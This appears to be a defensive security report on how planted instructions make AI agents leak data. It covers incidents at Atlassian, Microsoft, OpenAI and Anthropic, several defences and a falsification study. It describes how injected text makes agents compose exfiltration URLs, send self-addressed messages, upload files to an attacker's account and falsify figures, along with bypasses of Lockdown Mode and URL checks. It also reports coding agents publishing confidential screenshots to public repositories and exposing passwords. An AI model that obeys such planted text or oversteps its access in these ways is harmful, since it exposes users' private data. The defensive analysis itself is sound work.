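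Atlassian told SecurityWeek in August that it was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in further solutions (*Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*). It compared the attack to phishing, because a user must give Rovo untrusted content, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source.

This advice has limited value. A person can check who sent a file but may not be able to see an instruction inside it. PromptArmor notes that support tickets and connected services could also contain such instructions, and companies use Rovo to process this kind of material.

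Until Atlassian confirms a fix, customers can reduce the amount of data at risk by narrowing users' permissions and connecting fewer services, because Rovo can access only what the user can. Administrators can also block Rovo for particular apps, but The Hacker News warns that on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available if any of them still has Rovo turned on.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

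In the Antigravity, Copilot and Rovo attacks, the model composed an address that had not existed before the conversation. OpenAI's defence tests for this using the addresses recorded by a crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts.

When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, ordinary software checks whether the exact address is in this record. If it is, ChatGPT loads the page or image. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the warning about unverified links.

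Suppose a planted instruction gets the model to try to open a web address on the attacker's site that includes a line from a private email. The crawler is very unlikely to have encountered that address, because only the user and the assistant had the text in it. The address fails the check, and the request waits whether or not the model detected the attack.

A list of approved sites would be less precise. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted domain can lead to an attacker's server. A strict list would also block much of the web that people use.

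OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* gives the technical details, and Rehberger discusses it on Embrace The Red. OpenAI did not publish the criteria for its first check, from December 2023, and Rehberger found several ways around the check. He noticed stronger protection around August 2025. As he understands it, once a user enters an address, ChatGPT also accepts that address for the rest of the chat session.

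An outsider may still learn something from which public pages an agent opens. If the agent chooses among N pages, each visit reveals at most log₂ N bits, so a choice between two pages reveals at most one bit. An address the agent writes itself can reveal far more, even a whole paragraph. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in the paper. He suggests slowing it further by storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session.

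Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the check and might leave it out of their products. The image flaw in Codex suggests he was right. PromptArmor reported it in April 2026, almost three months after OpenAI publicly explained how to prevent such leaks.

### Anthropic's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic's fetch tool refuses addresses that Claude composed. When Claude asks to open an address, software checks whether that address has already reached the conversation from an approved source, so the tool doesn't need a record of the public web. Willison tested the tool in the Claude app in September 2025 and could not use it to send data out.

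For developers who build on Claude, the approved sources at that time were the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, and earlier searches and page visits. Willison saw a weakness in this list because many applications paste outside text into what they label as the user's message, so a link in a stranger's email could count as the user's own. The same labelling problem made OpenClaw vulnerable in group chats.

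The damage from such a mistake is limited. An attacker who plants a complete address has to write it before seeing the private data, so the address can't contain that data. This is why Willison considers the ban on composed addresses the most protective part of the rule.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that small amounts of personal data could still leak because the rule also allowed links on pages the tool had already opened. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links in the pages it fetches.

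The flaw was in the rule, not in Anthropic's implementation of it. Anthropic's documentation from September 2025 listed earlier page visits as an approved source and warned of a remaining risk. The fix makes the tool less convenient because Claude can no longer use it to follow links from one page to the next. Claude now has to find the next page by searching or get the address from the user.

The two companies' rules have different drawbacks. OpenAI has to maintain a very large record of addresses, and a new or obscure page may trigger a warning because the crawler hasn't found it yet. Anthropic's rule accepts any page that a search returned, however new, but rejects an address that Claude supplies from its training data, even if the page is public and harmless.

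### Requests that the rules do not cover

Either rule would have blocked the composed addresses in *Silent Egress* and in the Antigravity, Copilot and Rovo attacks. But each rule only covers requests that pass through it. If a developer connects Claude to Slack, restricting Claude's fetch tool has no effect on links in Claude's messages, because Slack itself requests each link to generate the preview, so the developer still has to turn off previews.

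A user can also bypass the protection by clicking a link. Anthropic's rule limits which addresses the fetch tool opens but doesn't restrict the links Claude writes. ChatGPT warns about an unverified link, but the user can open it anyway. Lan and colleagues doubt that people can judge such requests, because an attacker can make a malicious request sound like a routine technical check. A dialog that shows the full address helps more than one that shows only the agent's explanation, though the user still has to recognise private data in a long string of characters.

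An agent may have more than one tool that can reach the internet, and a check in one doesn't limit the others. Antigravity's agent, for example, could run commands as well as open web pages. A developer has to give every such tool the same check or restrict the network they all use.

Neither rule removes a planted instruction from the context. OpenAI says that its check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from trying to deceive the user. An attacker who can't get data out could still distort an answer or persuade the user to visit a harmful site whose address is already public.

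OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts images and also limits outbound network requests, which OpenAI says helps prevent the last stage of data theft (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has begun to offer the mode on personal accounts, including free ones.

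## Files, messages and uploads the agent produces

Checks on images, links and web requests apply when an agent displays an answer or opens a page. Agents also save reports, send messages and upload files, and days may pass before anyone opens this output.

The program that opens a file or message determines what it loads. A chat window may block outside images, but if the agent puts the same text into an email, the mail program applies its own rules. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, saves the files it creates to the storage services OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* explains that users can preview many of these files in the conversation or open them in another program. Several programs may therefore display the same file, and weak rules in any one of them can be enough to cause a leak.

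The person who opens the output may not be the one who gave the agent its task. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat app, stay in the channel's history, where recipients' apps may preview any links. An agent that reorganises folders can also move a confidential file to where more people can open it. A colleague who later opens such a post or file can't tell what the agent had read beforehand.

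Delay also makes a leak harder to trace. If data leaves only when somebody opens a message, the agent may have been idle for days by then, and its activity log for that moment will contain nothing unusual.

### Blocked answers in OpenAI's log viewer

OpenAI's log viewer loaded an image that PromptArmor's mock identity-checking tool had already blocked. The tool's developers could not have fixed this, because the log page belongs to OpenAI.

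The tool's choice of defence also made no difference. PromptArmor points out that the log still contains the original answer whether the application applies a content security policy, strips images from answers or shows only plain text. Stripping the image can even make a review more likely, because it may leave an oddly empty reply, and a user who marks that reply as bad gives a developer a reason to open the log.

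Investigators need to see exactly what the model wrote, so deleting the image from the log would destroy evidence. A log page that displayed answers as plain text would preserve the evidence without loading the image. PromptArmor found that a starter app OpenAI offers to developers also lacked protection against such images, so products built on it could have the same problem.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the fix it promised in January 2026 is complete.

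### Messages to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud and can send email, post in Teams and manage files with the user's permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* calls user approval the product's "primary safety mechanism". Before the agent sends a message, the user is supposed to see a preview and decide whether to allow it.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an exception for messages sent only to the user. The agent sent these immediately, and users had no setting to change this. Such messages could still disclose information to others because they could contain external images, which Teams or Outlook requested when the user opened the message.

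In the demonstration, the planted instruction came from a skill the user had uploaded. The data at risk were download links that let anyone who had them fetch a file without signing in. A web address can hold only a limited amount of stolen text, but a download link fits easily and exposes a whole document.

Teams made the request. No control required approval for messages to oneself or restricted outside images in messages the agent wrote. The conversation showed the agent's actions but not the content of the message, so a user who checked each step would still have missed the problem.

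The attack worked in all five trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could still be about one half. PromptArmor first let the product choose between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, then tested Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7, the stronger model, exposed more documents because it did the user's task better, searching more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

Users can also schedule a task such as a weekly review, and the agent could then repeat the leak with nobody watching. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* explains that Copilot may ask for approvals when the user sets up a recurring task, so that it can run unattended later, but the user can't review messages the agent hasn't written yet. The same page says Copilot needs approval for "Actions involving other people", such as sending emails. A message to oneself falls outside that wording, so the exception may be deliberate.

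PromptArmor published the finding to warn users because it considered the behavior a consequence of the product's design rather than a specific bug. It had separately reported to Microsoft a flaw that let data leave the agent's sandbox directly. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly about the messages, and it is unclear whether the agent still sends them without approval. The product was in preview at the time of the finding. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* reports that Microsoft made it generally available on 16 June 2026, while support for data loss prevention, which restricts how sensitive data can be used, was still "coming soon".

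Administrators can block file downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which prevents the agent from obtaining the links. Users can then open those files only in a browser, not in desktop Word or Excel, and can't print or sync them. Most companies would probably accept these limits only for their most sensitive sites.

### Uploads under someone else's account

An upload can leak data even if no one opens anything. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on the user's computer. It executes commands in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can access only the folders the user shares and connect only to approved sites.

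In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal a user's files. A user shared a folder of confidential property documents, added a file containing a planted instruction, and asked for an analysis. The agent uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The document included financial figures and parts of social security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route.

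The request came from a command inside the virtual machine. The allowlist let it through because Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. An exact-address check like the one OpenAI applies to links would not have helped, because customers upload to the same public address and the stolen data was in the uploaded file. The system lacked a check on whose account would receive the file.

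Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described this route in 2025 for Claude's code tool, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged the report but did not fix the flaw. For the Cowork preview, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes Willison, who considers it unfair to expect this of people who don't program. His objection is hard to dispute here, since the user would have had to expand the agent's command and recognise an upload to the wrong account.

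Anthropic acknowledged the risk and updated the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later described the finished repair, which routes requests to Anthropic's API through a proxy, a program that inspects them. The proxy accepts only requests carrying the session token that Cowork issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects keys for other accounts. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch an outside address, the kind of relay that attackers used against Microsoft's image policy. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'.

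This control doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack, and it removes the cause for Anthropic's own service. Any other approved service where outsiders can open accounts would need a similar check. Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as a "capability grant", which matches the lesson of the Teams and Bing relays. InfoQ (2026) took the same view in its July coverage of the redesign.

Anthropic also writes that defences in the model could not have helped in the Cowork case, because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That argument is more convincing for another incident it describes, an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, since the request appeared to come from the user. In the Cowork case, the instruction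 came from a file, and developers train models to distrust such instructions. Anthropic itself reports that single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed only about 0.1 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

The virtual machine also keeps out the monitoring software that companies run on employees' computers. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but they can't watch its activity live as they can with other programs.

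### Screenshots that agents made public

Private data can leak without an attacker. On 29 September 2026, the security firm Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. It attributed the leak to coding agents. The organisations included a leading AI developer and one of the world's largest technology companies.

Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that some coding agents put screenshots in a public repository while handling a routine request. A developer would ask an agent to change how a page looks and attach screenshots so that colleagues could review the result. GitHub's image upload for code reviews works only in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some used a public repository instead.

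Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, using a private test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers would be unable to see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one. It found a way to do what the developer asked but did not consider that the screenshots were confidential.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing page that showed a utility company's records. The agent ran on an employee's laptop and used the employee's personal GitHub account, so the company's security team did not notice. In 93 per cent of cases, such images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so a company that checks only its own GitHub organisation will not find them. Software that scans repositories for secrets may also miss them because it reads text, not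 images.

Developers at about a third of the organisations ran gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. People can also use the tool themselves, so they may have published some of the images. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week and used it to publish over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features that were weeks or months from release.

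Glow, which sells protection for company computers, did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't check its count. The number of images doesn't show how much harm they did, since many screenshots of unfinished software reveal little.

The agents made these uploads with the developers' own GitHub accounts. Requiring approval before an agent creates a public repository would have given the developers a chance to stop the uploads. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should configure agents not to work unattended.

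Glow began notifying the organisations on 9 September. Each organisation has to find and delete its own images, including those in former employees' accounts, and replace any passwords visible in the images. Deleting the images does not remove copies that other people have already made.

A filter for planted instructions would not have helped in these cases, because there were none to block. An accidental leak requires only two of Willison's three conditions, private data and a way to send it out. Udinmwen (2026) reports another accident in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and exposed live passwords.

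### False and hidden content in generated documents

A document can cause harm after it leaves the system even if it contains no private data. Industrial companies can use language models to turn supplier documents into safety summaries, customs records and quality reports. The European Union will soon require digital product passports, which hold structured information about a product, for nearly everything sold there. Other software often reads such documents, so a false figure can spread to systems that never received the original supplier document.

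In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards tested how easily planted instructions could corrupt this work. They gave five models six tasks, such as writing maintenance orders or extracting prices from suppliers' offers, with five invented source documents for each task. Each planted instruction had one of five aims: to override the original request, leave out information, falsify it, break the required format, or disclose something that should have stayed out of the document. The researchers put each instruction either in the source document or at the end of the prompt.

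They describe three versions of each attack, but that would make 4,500 trials. Their total of 3,000 matches two versions:

6 tasks × 5 documents × 5 models × 5 aims × 2 positions × 2 versions = 3,000.

The attacks succeeded in 1,953 trials, or 65.1 per cent. Falsification worked best in every task, with success rates from 74 per cent for suppliers' offers to 97 per cent for maintenance orders. It always succeeded against GPT-4o. A Claude Sonnet model resisted at least 95 per cent of attacks for each of the other aims, but it falsified information in 45 per cent of trials.

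Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like ordinary editing, while a demand to ignore earlier instructions is conspicuous. This is plausible, and it also makes falsification hard for a filter to catch. Li's test documents misled models with false text alone, whereas the models in Watson and colleagues' study had the true figure and replaced it.

The overall attack success rate depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small, openly published models, on which attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time. The rate was 55.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet. The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in others, so it is unclear which version the 10.7 per cent figure refers to.

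Attacks also succeeded more often when the instruction was at the end of the prompt (73.2 per cent of trials) than when it was in the source document (57.0 per cent). A dishonest supplier normally controls only the document, so the lower figure is the better guide to that threat.

The researchers measured success by searching each output for text that the attack was meant to produce, so a warning could count as a success if it quoted the planted text while rejecting it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet noted that it had ignored an instruction to change a price and had used the correct price. In another, it flagged a confidential passage as a possible leak, but its note repeated the internal reference number that the attacker wanted to expose. The note became part of the document, so anyone who received the document would also see the number.

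The invented documents may be simpler than real ones, and Watson and colleagues did not check how accurate the models were without an attack. They also did not test whether a reviewer or the receiving software would have caught the false entries. They recommend comparing important facts across several sources and having people review the output. Reviewers need the source documents, because a false price or hazard class can look normal in the finished document.

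Even a careful reviewer can miss private data hidden in ordinary-looking output. There is little public evidence that attackers have used agents this way. In the four data-theft demonstrations Willison logged between January and mid-July 2026, the data left through web requests, image addresses or a file upload.

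## Controls before reading, before acting and before sending

To steal data with a planted instruction, an attacker has to get the instruction to the model, change what the agent does and get the data out. Developers can put controls at each point. The table below orders the common controls by where they act and marks each as probabilistic or deterministic, as Microsoft defines those terms.

| Where it acts | Control | Type | Main cost |
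|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Marking outside text | Probabilistic | The model may do its task less well |
| Before reading | Classifier | Probabilistic | False alarms and delay |
| Before acting | Limited permissions | Deterministic | The agent can't use data it can't open |
| Before acting | Rules on tool calls | Deterministic for the calls they cover | Someone has to write and maintain them |
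| Before acting | Human approval | The pause is deterministic, the person's decision is not | Interruptions and less unattended work |
| Before sending | Blocking outside images and untrusted links | Deterministic | Missing pictures and links |
| Before sending | Checking or blocking web requests | Deterministic | Warnings, and pages that are out of date or unavailable |

The label "deterministic" holds only for a control that works as designed, which the allowlists at Microsoft and Salesforce did not.

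### Marking and screening outside text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, helps a model distinguish the user's request from outside text. The software changes the outside text in a recognisable way, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey any instructions in the changed text. There are three versions. Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout, so every part of a long document is marked. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request.

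The versions differ in how easy they are to build, how well they prevent injections and how much they interfere with the task. Encoding separates the two kinds of text most clearly, but the model has to decode a document before it can summarise it. Rendering outside text as images, as Zhang and colleagues did, has a similar trade-off.

All three are probabilistic because the model can still ignore the mark. The *Silent Egress* experiment tested a combination of tags and a warning, which the model ignored in more than half of the runs. This combination closely resembles the delimiting version of Spotlighting, though the experiment did not test Spotlighting itself.

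A classifier examines the text before the model acts on it. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or respond another way, and the company's security team can receive an alert.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that such classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Early injections were often blunt orders, which models have become better at ignoring. The most effective recent ones resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

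OpenAI compares catching such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A classifier may be given a polite request to send an employee's details to a compliance system, but it can't check whether the company uses that system. OpenAI doesn't report how often classifiers miss these emails. In at least one documented case, EchoLeak, the attack got past Microsoft's classifier.

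Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent and rewarded it for attacks that worked. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulator, read a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it.

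One attack it found was a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from this programme and gave it to all Atlas users. The company published no success rates from before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online fraud, unlikely ever to be fully solved.

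### Permissions, tool rules and approval

An agent that obeys an attacker can do only what its permissions allow. Microsoft points out that these attacks depend on the assistant having the same access as its user. A company can label sensitive files and set a rule that stops Copilot from summarising them, which protects the files whatever the model does. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends that agents receive permissions only when they need them and lose them after each use. OpenAI advises Atlas users to run the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires access.

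A rule that blocks an attacker's requests also blocks the same requests from the owner. An employee who wants a summary of a labelled contract, for example, has to read it without Copilot's help. Permissions also offer limited protection for a mail assistant, because the inbox it needs is the private data an attacker wants.

Rules on tool calls are more selective, because ordinary software checks each call before it runs. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps refunds. When a deception works, the cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

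A more ambitious approach is information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. Microsoft researchers built one such system, FIDES. It applies the same restrictions to every untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. This is probably also a drawback in everyday use, because the restrictions cover the many harmless emails from outside the company that users often want an assistant to act on.

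Human approval, which Microsoft calls the last line of defence, puts a person between the model's decision and the action. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Atlas asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email.

Software can ensure that an agent waits for a person's approval, but the person may still give the wrong answer. OpenAI advises users to check that the action is correct and that the information is appropriate to share there. Users can do this only if the approval request shows both the action and the information, and Antigravity's did not. A product can also exempt too much from approval, as Copilot Cowork did with messages to the user's own inbox.

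Approval also takes time, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that works overnight. A developer can reduce interruptions by requiring approval only for risky actions, but then needs a rule that reliably identifies them.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues combined screening, tool rules and human approval in an add-on for OpenClaw. When they reran LivePI's 169 attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, none succeeded, compared with 46 without the defence.

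Before the model reads the text, the first layer searches it for six families of suspicious patterns, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions and false claims of authority. The researchers call this layer deterministic because the same text always produces the same result. It isn't deterministic in Microsoft's sense, since an attacker can get past it with wording the patterns don't cover.

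The second layer checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The decision depends on the tool, the details of the call, any warnings from the first layer and what happened earlier in the session. For example, if the agent has already opened sensitive data, a later call that could send data out goes to review. When rules give different verdicts, the strictest one applies.

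Zhao and colleagues tested how much this disturbed normal work by giving the protected agent 123 ordinary tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw. Of 899 tool calls, 8 went to review and 1 was blocked. That is about one interruption per 100 calls, or one every 14 tasks.

Both results look excellent, but the researchers wrote some of the rules against the attacks in their own test. They added seven rules for this environment to the general ones, including one each for cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings and access to email, all of which LivePI's attackers target. Four of the attackers' five goals include sending an email, so a rule about email alone would apply to most of the test, though in two of those four the email only confirms damage already done.

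A rule against changing the firewall should stop an attack that changes the firewall. That is little evidence that the defence would stop an attack with a goal the researchers did not foresee, such as altering a figure in a report or deleting calendar entries. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed the defence at LivePI's attacks and don't claim general protection. A stronger test would fix the rules first, then have other people choose the goals, write the attacks and revise them after seeing what the defence stops.

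The researchers also counted an attack as stopped when the software sent it to a person for review. The zero is therefore accurate only if that person would have refused every such attack, including those that a forged approval record made look routine. The researchers don't report how many attacks the software blocked outright and how many it left to a reviewer.

They also don't report results for each layer alone. The second layer probably stopped the four repository attacks, because those contain no planted instruction for the first layer to find. Either layer may have stopped each of the other 42.

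The low number of interruptions may also reflect which tools the rules covered. Zhao and colleagues note that their seven rules did not cover many of the tools PinchBench uses, and that a deployment with more sensitive resources might see more reviews. Someone who uses OpenClaw mainly for email could face many more approval requests under a rule that sends email access to review. The researchers counted interruptions but did not report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence.

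### Stopping data on its way out

The last group of controls is designed for cases where the earlier ones have failed. OpenAI says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a web page can be a source, and a tool that opens web addresses can be a sink.

OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to send secret information from a conversation to an outsider, and that most of these fail because the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI relies on Safe Url, which applies OpenAI's check for public addresses. If a request might carry information from the conversation to a third party, Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to find another way. It also covers pages that the agent opens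 in Atlas and searches run by Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that asks the user about unexpected connections.

Microsoft also blocks images and certain untrusted links, and says it looks for variants of the flaw after each report. The later attacks through Teams and Bing suggest that such variants are hard to find, even for a company that knows its own services.

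Anthropic's rule against composed addresses also applies at this stage. None of these controls depends on recognising a hostile message, so a more persuasive email doesn't help an attacker get past them.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest controls are in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting. The company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations on 13 February, intended for users such as executives and security teams. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

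With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from copies that OpenAI has already stored, so opening a page sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode turns off some other features completely because OpenAI could not give strong guarantees for them. These include Deep Research, file downloads from the web and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Lockdown Mode is consistent with this because it limits what the software sends, not how the model responds.

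Connected apps are harder to restrict because many employees need them for their work. On organisation-managed accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less likely to leak data, because it changes nothing that an outsider could see. It advises against any action that writes to an app, such as posting to a public code repository, when administrators can't be sure who will see the result.

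The setting limits ChatGPT considerably. Search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT can't book a trip or research a topic at length. Users of personal accounts can avoid these limits by turning the setting off for a single chat, but that chat then lacks the extra protection.

In *5th June 2026*, Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and no AI system decides whether to apply them. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that the mode was not meant for everyone but was worth the lost functions for people at higher risk.

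OpenAI has also changed how it describes the danger. When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, the company stated in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. By early December 2026, OpenAI had removed that statement from its help page and described prompt injection there as "a known security risk".

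The same page warns that Lockdown Mode can't guarantee that no data will leave. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a way around Lockdown Mode that the security firm Check Point found in ChatGPT's previews of web pages. ChatGPT displays these previews in a sandbox meant to stop them from contacting outside sites without the user's consent. But a preview could open content that the sandbox didn't restrict, and that content could send the conversation to an outside site. In the desktop app, this required no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

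Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another outbound channel, which the company had found earlier in the year. The supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code had a path to the public internet, and messages and uploaded files could leave through it without the user's approval. OpenAI closed the path on 20 February, according to The Hacker News (2026), and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

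### A worked example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how the controls differ. Suppose attackers send 10,000 hostile messages to an assistant that can leak data in two equally effective ways, through images in its answers and through its web tool. The model obeys 5 per cent of the messages, which causes 500 leaks.

| Control | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Classifier that stops 90% of hostile messages | 50 |
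| One of the two exits closed | Up to 500 |
| Classifier, with one exit closed | Up to 50 |
| Both exits closed | 0 |

The classifier lets 1,000 messages through, and the model obeys 5 per cent of those:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50.

This assumes that the classifier catches messages the model would obey as often as those it would ignore. If OpenAI is right about social engineering, the messages that deceive the model may also be the hardest to detect. Suppose the classifier still stops 9,000 messages but catches only half of the 500 dangerous ones. Its detection rate is still 90 per cent, but 250 leaks remain.

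Blocking one output channel may not reduce leaks if attackers can switch to another. If half of the messages could use only images and half only the web tool, blocking images would cut the leaks from 500 to 250. But an attacker who notices that images no longer load can write the next messages for the web tool, which would bring the number back to 500.

If there are only two exits, closing both prevents data from leaving. The model still follows the instructions in 500 messages, which can do other damage, such as putting false statements into answers. If the developer has overlooked a third exit, such as link previews, as many as 500 messages could again cause data to leave.

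The table leaves out false alarms, which also affect whether a classifier is worth using. Suppose the assistant also reads a million ordinary messages, and the classifier wrongly stops 1 per cent of them. That is 10,000 messages, more than the 9,000 hostile ones it catches. A stricter classifier might catch more attacks, but it would probably also withhold more of the user's ordinary mail.

### The argument over partial protection

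In September 2025, an article in The Economist proposed that AI developers should think like Victorian engineers. Those engineers could not be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than necessary. A developer who can't fully trust a model would likewise add extra safeguards.

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, agrees with much of this but thinks the approach doesn't suit security, where "99% is a failing grade". Attackers look for the one message that gets through. Willison would rather remove one of the three conditions for theft.

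In the invented example, each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a leak with the classifier in place. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a single target would need about 139 messages for an even chance of success, compared with 14 without the classifier. That is about ten times as many, but software can easily write and send 139 emails, and an attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer.

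Microsoft argues for layered defenses, in which each layer can catch something that another has missed. It assumes that some injections will succeed and combines measures to prevent them, detect them and limit their effects. It compares this with older software, where several protections make it harder to turn a programming error into a working attack.

Like Willison, Microsoft prefers deterministic controls. It cites the "hard guarantees" they offer and says that its approach does not rely on blocking every injection. It also uses probabilistic measures, partly because nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injections. Willison's objection applies most strongly to developers who install a classifier but don't restrict the channels through which data can leave.

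For data theft, the published cases mostly support him. In EchoLeak, a better classifier would probably only have slowed the researchers down, but an image policy with no relay on its approved list would have stopped the automatic leak however they worded the email.

Yet output channels that developers believed they had closed have repeatedly turned out to be open, even in a setting as strict as Lockdown Mode. While such a gap exists, only the model's resistance and any classifier stand in an attacker's way. They reduce leaks and give the security team a chance to notice the attempts, so they are worth keeping as a backup to a deterministic control, but not as a replacement for one.

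According to Microsoft, extra layers also add complexity, slow responses, block some legitimate actions and require continued spending on testing and upkeep. A small company that can afford to maintain only a few controls would probably gain more from blocking outside images and turning off link previews than from tuning a classifier, because its users would lose little and the protection wouldn't depend on how an attacker words a message.

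Some agents have to send data out to do their job. A sales assistant has to write to customers, and a coding agent often has to publish code. For these agents, a developer can limit the recipients, require approval for new ones and keep unrelated private data away from the agent. The remaining risk depends on the model and on the person who approves the messages.

Closing output channels does not stop false content, such as that in the supplier documents Watson and colleagues tested. The altered price or hazard class goes out in the document the user asked for, through the channel the user wants to use. Marking the source text and training the model can make such errors less likely, but neither is guaranteed to prevent them.
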